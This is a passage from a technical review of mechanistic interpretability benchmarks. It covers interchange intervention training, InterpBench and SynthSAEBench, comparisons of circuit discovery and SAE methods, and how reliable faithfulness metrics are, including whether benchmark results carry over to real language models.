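second unit = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

With both inputs true (1 rather than 0), the units add up to 1.05, so the network correctly answers "true". It also gets the other three cases right. But if we take the first unit's value from a run on (true, false) and the second's from a run on (false, true), the algorithm has two true values and outputs "true", while the network's units add up to only 0.95 and it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raised the two larger weights by about 0.05 and slightly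 adjusted the output layer, after which all 32 swaps worked. The network's ordinary answers did not change, so checking them alone could not have revealed the update.

### Keeping the rest of the network out of the computation

IIT only swaps the parts of a network that have a counterpart in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger using an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is supposed to do the computation. The network can give perfect answers, and that component can pass every swap, even though the other two still affect the output.

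For instance, suppose the chosen component writes 3x + 2, the second writes x, the third writes −x, and the network adds them up. For x = 4, the output is 14 + 4 − 4 = 14, which is correct. If we give the chosen component its value for x = 10, the output is 32 + 4 − 4 = 32, as the algorithm predicts. But if we give only the second component its value for x = 10, the output is 14 + 10 − 4 = 20. The second component affects the output, although the answer key leaves it out, and IIT never includes this swap.

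Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds swaps outside the circuit and penalises the network if they change its output. It uses three losses, each of which measures the distance between two outputs:

intervention loss = distance(algorithm's output after a swap, network's output after the matching swap)

strictness loss = distance(correct output, network's output after a swap outside the circuit)

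behaviour loss = distance(correct output, network's output with no swap)

The behaviour loss keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes on it. In a trial on four tasks, training worked best when the strictness loss counted half as much as each of the other losses. A lower weight let components outside the circuit interfere more, and a higher weight made the circuit follow the algorithm less closely.

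To see whether the extra loss worked, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time in networks trained with and without it. Components outside the circuit often changed the output in networks trained without the loss. Across 16 models trained with it, swapping an outside component changed at most 9% of outputs, and in 12 of those models every such effect rounded to zero.

### What the release contains

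InterpBench has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them to follow Tracr programs. TracrBench supplied 59 of these programs, and GPT-4 wrote the other 26. The tasks include reversing a list, spotting words typical of spam, and computing the running fraction of "x" tokens (frac_prevs).

The last model performs a simplified version of indirect object identification. One layer finds where a name is repeated, another relays which name to suppress, and a third raises the probability of every other name. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for MIB, which let them check edges against a known circuit instead of relying on faithfulness.

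The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models. Gupta and colleagues trained these until they scored 100% on validation data for both interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The 69 models they added later scored at least 99.6% on both.

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most compiled models have. Gupta and colleagues assigned each head in the program to a random head in the same layer, which left spare heads outside the circuit. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on one GPU.

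### How natural are the models?

Gupta and colleagues compared compiled networks, networks trained with SIIT, and networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For one weight matrix in the frac_prevs networks, they compared the distribution of weights with the ordinary network's using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

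They also compared how the networks respond to ACDC, a circuit discovery method. They ran it with a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their average activations, and recorded how accurate each network remained. Across five tasks, the accuracies of SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. ACDC also tended to find the right edges more easily in compiled networks, as one would expect if their circuits are unrealistically tidy.

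Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86). The strictness loss may therefore make networks slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to be sure.

The ordinary networks in these tests were also small transformers trained on a single task, unlike the language model GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues swapped GPT-2 Small's components one at a time on the indirect object task, leaving out the first MLP, which the original researchers had not studied. Swapping a component of the published circuit changed the output only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. In 11 of the 16 main InterpBench models, swapping any component of the circuit changed every output. InterpBench circuits are therefore probably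 much easier to tell apart from the rest of the network than a language model's circuits.

### Which methods find the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues scored methods by edge-level AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Conmy and colleagues used on compiled models. Suppose a network has three true edges and four false ones, giving 12 pairs of one true and one false edge. A method that ranks the true edge higher in 11 of those pairs has an AUROC of 11/12, or 0.92. Researchers can use AUROC to compare methods without choosing a cut-off for each one.

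They tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of *subnetwork probing*. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components a network needs, with a penalty that encourages it to keep few of them. The second version does the same for edges. ACDC did best overall:

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
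| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

Conmy and colleagues found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good on a few human-made and compiled circuits. Their scores differ clearly on InterpBench, although part of the gap may come from how edges were scored. Subnetwork probing on components doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever the method kept the components at both ends. This can include edges that the algorithm never uses.

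The result for subnetwork probing on edges looks odd because an effect size of 0.54 is tiny. Gupta and colleagues say they used an unpaired test, but with 16 models such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published p-values fit a paired test, which compares the methods on each model and can detect a small but consistent advantage. A paired test is also the better choice here because every method ran on the same models. However, five methods make ten possible pairs, and the simplest correction for that many comparisons lowers the 5% threshold to 0.005. ACDC's lead over EAP and over subnetwork probing on components remains significant at that threshold, but its lead over the edge version doesn't.

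Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but finding no significant difference across 16 models is weak evidence for that. EAP-IG did better in a later comparison, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They ran both methods on ten of the newer InterpBench models, kept every circuit the same size as the known one, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% on every model, while ACDC's averages ranged from 96.6% to 99.4%. Plain EAP was erratic, averaging 99.7% on one model and 25.8% on another. Because the test compares only outputs, it doesn't show which method found more of the correct edges.

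### A method that never intervenes

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits without replacing activations. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that keeps only the strongest connections. Across the 16 main models and the indirect object model, it averaged 3.2 errors per circuit (missed or wrongly included edges), compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG and 3.6 for EAP. CircuitLasso tied with EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 main models and was about three times as fast.

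Two components can be correlated without one affecting the other, so it is surprising that a method based on correlations does so well. SIIT may partly explain this. Gupta and colleagues note that its strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant across a task's inputs. A constant component correlates with nothing, so a method like CircuitLasso has few spurious correlations to pick up. In a language model, many components respond to the input for reasons unrelated to the task being studied, so InterpBench may be too easy for methods that rely on correlations.

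### Side effects of the training

The strictness loss penalises a component outside the circuit if replacing its activation with one from another input changes the output. Such a component can therefore still contribute to the output, as long as its contribution is the same for every input. In the 3x + 2 network, for example, an outside component could supply the 2. Replacing its activation with one from another input would not change the output, but replacing it with zero would make every answer wrong.

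Similar effects occur in InterpBench. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing symbols, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own components changed nothing, while zeroing one outside component changed 10% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero replacement as unreliable. Both points can be right because the two kinds of replacement need different reference circuits, as in the compiled frac_prevs model. Anyone who runs a discovery method with zero replacement on InterpBench is therefore scoring it against the wrong circuit.

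Another weakness is that training for the 16 main models swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For frac_prevs, no output was within 0.05 of the correct fraction. A model can thus score 100% on both intervention accuracies even though its circuit can't do the task alone. The outside components may have been compensating for one another, or replacing so many at once may have put the network in a state it never normally enters.

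The later models should have less of this problem. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggested combining the three losses into a single sum, and training became more stable when Gupta and colleagues did so. They also began swapping a random set of components outside the circuit together, including each with 50% probability. In ten of these models, Geng and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, and the circuits still agreed with the full models on 97–100% of answers. These figures are encouraging, though not directly comparable because Geng and colleagues used a different kind of replacement.

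Training to 100% may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small. When a network already gives one answer nearly all the probability, a small change barely affects its output. This may explain the poor results of EAP, the method most vulnerable to small gradients. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones. But a method that failed because of how these networks were trained might still work on large ones. The ranking of methods may also differ on real language models.

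### How reliable and how secret is the answer key?

SIIT controls which components affect the output, but not which connections they use. Each released model comes with a list of the edges in its circuit, and Geng and colleagues found that keeping only those edges can cut off signals that the circuit's components send along other edges. To reproduce the circuit's behaviour exactly, they had to keep every outgoing connection from each of its components. For a model that reverses a list if it is in ascending order, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. Many of the extra edges may carry nothing useful, but the training didn't prevent the model from using them. A method could therefore be penalised for finding an edge that the network uses.

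The list of circuit components is also imperfect. In the model that copies its input, swapping one of the listed components had no measurable effect. A method that correctly left that component out would be scored as missing part of the circuit.

The models and their circuits are also public, so developers can adjust a method until it recovers those circuits. A private version would be fairly easy to make, since training takes only hours and organisers could assign the program's heads to different places in the network each time. This would catch methods tuned to particular circuits, but not those tuned to features that all SIIT models share, such as small gradients and nearly constant components outside the circuit.

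InterpBench is also a poor test for SAEs, because each model runs only one small algorithm and has few features to separate. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which several known circuits share the same MLP. They hoped that the MLP's neurons would each respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models do, and that their models would therefore be a better test for SAEs.

### A benchmark for agents that explain circuits

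A known algorithm also makes it possible to check explanations in words. Haklay and colleagues had found that Claude could recite the published explanation of the indirect object circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced this risk by using InterpBench models, whose circuits are much less famous. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, leaves out indirect objects and covers 84 other circuits with 163 components. (Gupta and colleagues count 85 such models, but their lists include one task, removing repeated tokens, twice.)

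The agent receives the model, the components of its circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It describes what each component does and assigns it one of five roles:

- *Indicator:* detects a property of one token, such as whether it is "x".
- *Mapper:* transforms each position separately, for example by doubling a number.
- *Combiner:* merges two or more signals.
- *Aggregator:* summarises several positions, for example by counting.
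- *Router:* moves content from one position to another.

Finally, it describes the task the whole model performs. The researchers know the correct answers because they can trace each component back to a step in the RASP program.

Khan and colleagues also built an agent called HyVE, which observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. They ran HyVE with four language models:

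| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower score counted. Their verdicts agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

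The role scores are less impressive than they look. The first three roles apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads, and the agent knows which kind of component it is examining. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. Someone who always answered "mapper" for an MLP and "aggregator" for a head would get 104 out of 163 right, or 64%. Qwen barely beat that, and even Claude was only 15 points better.

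An agent can also work out the task from the examples without understanding the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model but chose its own approach. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did (77%), although it intervened in only 15 and never loaded the network in four cases. HyVE did better on the individual components, which better test whether an agent understands the mechanism.

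The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of ten tasks, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code was reliable, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correctly described tasks by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, three for GPT-5.4 and one for Qwen.

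Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a trained language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini's descriptions had scored best on the benchmark. Khan and colleagues had deliberately included components whose activations pointed towards the right answer but which the model could do without. Gemini often mistook these for components that produced the answer. AgenticInterpBench can't reveal this weakness because it tests agents only on components that belong to the circuit.

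## Can known-mechanism models show whether a metric rewards the right explanation?

Researchers have mostly used Tracr and InterpBench to test whether a method finds the known circuit. They can also use the known circuit to test a metric. The metric should give a perfect explanation the highest score, and it should rank an explanation that contains more of the truth above one that contains less.

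### Artificial activations with known features

InterpBench's models have too few features to test SAEs well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did without a network altogether and generated artificial activations from a list of known features. The standard version has 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program produces each activation in four steps:

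1. It chooses which features are active. The most common appear in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%, and some tend to appear together.
2. It enforces a hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which for a child feature grows with the strength of its parent.
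4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds them all up, along with a fixed offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. An SAE trains on the activations without access to the list of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than the models they describe.

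They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. An algorithm pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature so that the pairs match as closely as possible overall, and then

MCC = average over pairs of |cosine similarity between the SAE's direction and the true direction|

The F1 score concerns timing, and treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best:

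F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a true feature is present in 100 activations, and its SAE counterpart is active on 80 of those and on 40 others. Precision is 80/120, recall is 80/100, and F1 is about 0.73. An SAE whose latents have perfect directions but are active at the wrong times would have an MCC of 1 and a low F1.

No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations relatively badly. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations, though an SAE has to find it without labels.

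Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1. This design picks features one at a time. It takes the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the true directions to overlap more. As the overlap grew, reconstruction got worse for the other designs but better for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell. They were apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. A researcher who had only the reconstruction score would have chosen the wrong design.

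The artificial data follow the assumptions behind SAEs that every feature is a direction and that activations are sums of a few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesswork. The main pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the hierarchy and how often features appear. But when they made feature strengths much more variable, the oldest and simplest type of SAE had the best MCC.

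### Good reconstruction with few true features

These SAEs had only 4,096 features, too few to represent all 16,384, which might excuse their performance. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar experiment without this limitation. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

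In the more realistic version, some features appeared in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. SAEs with about the same reconstruction score therefore differed roughly fivefold in how many true features they recovered.

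Almost all the features the SAEs found were common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly everything else. This matters for safety research, where the concepts of interest may be rare.

In a simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, so the task was possible. BatchTopK reproduced about two-thirds of the variation but found a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active features for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

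We probably can't infer much about language models from the exact percentages, because the data are very crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. But one clear case is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, and the experiment provides several.

### Testing the SAE benchmarks themselves

Few researchers now rely on reconstruction alone, so SAEBench includes other metrics. Chanin used the SynthSAEBench data to check three of them: sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). The other two main quality tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL, need real text or a real language model, so artificial activations can't validate them.

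Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added a few controls. One control was a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true features and their exact activations. Chanin then made artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. A TPP task used four sibling features in place of four professions, and an SCR task used two features from different family trees in place of profession and gender.

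If a metric works, SAEs closer to the truth should score higher. Chanin measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric and the true quality measure rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, 10 features zeroed (usual setting) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
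| TPP, 500 features zeroed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 features zeroed (usual setting) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. Its row comes from tasks that combine features the SAE has room for with features it doesn't, and its correlations with MCC were also mostly good on simpler tasks. But when probes could use 16 features to detect a single true feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric can therefore identify a bad SAE but doesn't reliably rank good ones.

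At its usual setting, TPP had no relationship with MCC, and SAEs whose features were better detectors tended to score worse. Chanin also ran TPP on features outside the 4,096 most common, which the SAEs should hardly have learned. A valid metric should show no correlation there, but TPP's correlation with MCC rose to 0.42. Chanin suggests that TPP scores may depend on how an SAE mixes features. This explanation is tentative because the result varied a lot when Chanin changed the artificial data.

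At SCR's usual setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though the metric otherwise seems acceptable there. This is probably because the test zeroes ten features to remove one unwanted concept. The perfect SAE stores that concept in one or two features, so the test also removes eight or nine others that only tend to appear with it, some of which may be useful. This would also explain why SCR increasingly favours worse SAEs as the test zeroes more features. Whatever the cause, designers who maximised SCR would eventually move away from the perfect SAE.

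Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across modified versions of the data. That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version had only five new SAEs, too few for even a correlation of 0.90 to be statistically significant.

Even when the ground truth is fully known, someone has to choose how to score a metric against it. TPP with 500 features zeroed does fairly well when judged by MCC but badly when judged by F1. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either, which is generous. Researchers might care more about MCC if they want to steer a model, which requires the right directions, and more about F1 if they want to detect a concept, which requires features that activate at the right times.

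### How faithfulness depends on the replacement

For circuits, the score to test is faithfulness, which shifts with the way researchers replace activations. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into whole attention heads or into their separate inputs
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere, on one edge, or along one path through the network
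- whether the new value is zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input
- whether to replace activations at every token or only at some
- whether to start from the original sentence and remove information, or start from an altered sentence and put information back
- whether to replace activations inside the circuit or outside it

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. Some of these choices change what the test can detect. For example, if researchers run the model on an altered sentence and restore the circuit's original activations, information can also reach the output through edges that the circuit leaves out, so the test can give an incomplete circuit a good score.

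In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the human-made circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small with three kinds of replacement activations. Its faithfulness was 0.96 with average activations, 0.64 with activations from other sentences, and 0.91 with constants tuned to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Depending on the replacement, someone could describe the same circuit as nearly complete or as missing about a third of the behaviour.

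A test that gives higher scores isn't necessarily better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that replacing activations with ones from other inputs made good scores much easier to get than replacing them with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. The paper used averages because they gave more complete circuits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, activations from other sentences gave the lowest score, so neither kind of replacement is always stricter.

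Comparisons between circuits are also sensitive to such details. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and asked whether an ordinary network and a sparse one used the same circuit. They knew the proof rules, but not how the networks applied them. The two networks seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. Such a rule can pick the same heads in both networks just because of how it orders them. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply, and the overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

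### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A score that shifts with the replacement could still be useful if it always ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this on ten InterpBench models with known circuits and on four tasks whose circuits people had worked out by hand. In three of those tasks, GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, predicts acronyms, or gives a year later than a given one (Greater-Than). In the fourth, a four-layer transformer completes Python documentation.

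To keep discovery methods from affecting the results, they built the incorrect circuits themselves. They started with the known or human-made circuit and replaced some of its components, from just one to three-quarters of them, with the same number from elsewhere in the model. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, so none could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

They gave each circuit two scores:

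- *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 validation prompts, measured by KL divergence. They calculated it separately for replacement with zeros, with averages and with activations from another prompt.
- *Held-out agreement* is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with activations from another prompt as the replacement. (For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit gives a later year.)

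If B is the circuit with better held-out agreement and W is the worse one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

agreement(B) > agreement(W), but faithfulness(W) > faithfulness(B)

On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values came from another prompt. When the values were zeros, it misranked 53.4%, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher had on average 26 points less held-out agreement.

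The comparisons that involve a known circuit bear most directly on whether faithfulness rewards the right explanation. The InterpBench models provide 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited copy:

| Replacement used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked | Median loss in agreement | Pairs with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 50 (2.8%) | 0.1 points | 0 |
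| Averages | 84 (4.7%) | 0.4 points | 1 |
| Zeros | 539 (30.5%) | 7.2 points | 364 |

Faithfulness scores were almost never seriously wrong when activations were replaced with ones from another prompt. They failed when the replacements were zeros, which is less surprising given that InterpBench's answer key doesn't hold under zero replacement. The result is still a strong argument against using zeros to score circuits in these models.

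Geng and colleagues then repeated the test on circuits that automatic methods had found. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. These are the misranking rates for the four tasks with human-made circuits:

| Discovery method | Another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
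| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Two other faithfulness formulas, based on differences in logits (the model's raw scores for each answer) and in probabilities, gave similar overall rates when the replacement came from another prompt. Geng and colleagues conclude that better search methods alone can't solve the problem, since a method may find a better circuit that may then be rejected because of its score.

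### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model. When researchers replace those signals, the components receive inputs they would never normally get, and some circuits are more robust to this than others. Faithfulness may therefore reward a circuit for being robust to the replacement.

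To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit had at least 0.5 points less held-out agreement. They left the circuits unchanged, restored some of the full model's original signals outside them, and recalculated faithfulness. Trying up to 50 sets of signals per pair, they found a single set that corrected the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component.

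These results show that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but not that they distort it in a particular direction. With up to 50 attempts per pair, restoring signals might overturn many rankings, including correct ones. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs. If most of those also flipped, the experiment would show that the rankings are fragile, not that restoring context repairs them.

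### Is the better circuit really better?

The argument depends on held-out agreement being a good standard, but held-out agreement also measures behaviour under replaced signals. If replacement distorts faithfulness, it can distort the standard too. The 53.4% result on Greater-Than shows that replacement with zeros and replacement from another prompt rank circuits differently. If Geng and colleagues had used zeros for their standard, the same disagreements would have counted against replacement from another prompt.

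Their choice has some independent support. The known InterpBench circuits do almost perfectly on held-out agreement, and circuits generally do worse as more of their components are wrong. But InterpBench trained its models with swaps from other inputs, so its circuits were bound to do well under that kind of replacement. The standard can also be too lenient. In one InterpBench model, circuits still agreed with the full model on 90% of answers after Geng and colleagues swapped out three-quarters of the circuits' edges.

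Faithfulness may also be right in some of the apparent misrankings. Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and gives the correct one a probability of 90% in one sentence and 51% in another. Circuit B gives it 60% both times, so it always chooses the same name as the model. Circuit W gives it 90% and 49%, so it disagrees on the second sentence. Held-out agreement favours B by 100% to 50%. But W's average KL divergence from the model is 0.0004, compared with 0.12 for B, and most researchers would probably consider W the better account of the model.

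Many of the differences are also tiny. Among the discovered circuits for the four human-studied tasks, the median loss from a misranking was 0.67 points when both scores used replacement from another prompt. On most of these tasks, a circuit's agreement score comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each), so 0.67 points is two answers. Only 36 of 5,316 pairs (0.7%) were misranked with a loss of 5 points or more. The share is low partly because many of the discovered circuits were similar in quality, but it was also about 0.7% among the deliberately edited circuits, which varied much more.

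The headline rates suggest a broader failure than the evidence supports. Faithfulness is unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality, and changing the replacement can reverse even large differences. But when the replacement stays the same, a much worse circuit seldom gets the higher faithfulness score.

Researchers could use the edited circuits to test faithfulness more directly, without relying on held-out agreement. They could count how often a circuit with half of its known components swapped out gets a higher faithfulness score than one with a twentieth swapped out. They would first have to remove from the answer key any edges that do nothing, because swapping those out doesn't make an explanation worse. SAE researchers can already grade how wrong an explanation is with MCC and F1, but circuit researchers have no agreed measure for this, even when they know the right circuit.

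### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Held-out agreement barely reflects whether a circuit reproduces a model's rare mistakes, and testing on known-mechanism models can't reveal this flaw. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 Small made only 225 mistakes in 26,000 test sentences. A circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. The human-made circuit scores 99% on this task under Geng and colleagues' standard.

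Zhang and colleagues, largely the same researchers, scored the model's correct and incorrect answers separately. When they used average activations as the replacement, the human-made circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15% of its mistakes. Circuits from three automatic methods matched between 11% and 42% of the mistakes, even though all three methods were designed to match the model's full output rather than the right answer.

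Part of the gap could arise because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where any small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank on several science-question tasks but persisted for every circuit they tested on indirect objects.

They then searched for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the human-made circuit raised the share of mistakes it reproduced on new sentences from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. This worked better than adding random heads or biasing the output towards the wrong name, so the added heads probably help cause the errors. This gap could not have appeared in InterpBench, because its designers trained the models until the models made almost no mistakes.

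## Do results on known-mechanism models carry over to real language models?

InterpBench's models are small, and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model needs many to predict the next word. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on these models may not represent results on larger ones, but they defend the benchmark as a worst-case test that any good method should pass. On this view, failing the benchmark is strong evidence against a method, though passing it is only weak evidence that the method works on real language models.

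The claim about success is hard to dispute. The claim about failure assumes that built models are easier than language models in every way that matters to the method. Suppose half of all methods work on language models, and that 90% of the methods that work pass a test on built models, as do 60% of those that don't. A method that passes then has a 60% chance of working on language models, and one that fails has a 20% chance. But if some peculiarity of built models makes good methods fail more often, so that only 60% of them pass, a method has a 50% chance of working whether it passes or fails, the same as before the test.

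EAP shows that this can happen. It did poorly on InterpBench, probably because the training left very small gradients. But on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, its circuits match the full model as closely as EAP-IG's do, with a CMD of 0.03 for both (lower is better). EAP does worse than EAP-IG in Qwen, so it is probably the weaker method. Even so, anyone who discarded it because of InterpBench would have lost a very fast method that works well on at least some language models.

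### Comparing the rankings

MIB allows a more systematic comparison because Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on a built model and on ordinary language models. The built model performs a simplified version of the indirect object task, and they scored each method by how well it ranked the model's known edges (AUROC, higher is better). They used CMD to score the methods on the language models.

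| Method | Built model (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Qwen (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying each layer's activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, tuned constant values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
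| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Neuron version of EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuron version of EAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| *Random circuits* | *0.44* | *0.75* | *0.72* |

Exact patching did worse than random on the built model but best on GPT-2 Small. EAP with average values came second on the built model and seventh of ten on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two models' scores, but their scores give a rank correlation of −0.03 across the ten methods, leaving out the random circuits. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a method's rank on the built model doesn't help predict its rank on GPT-2 Small.

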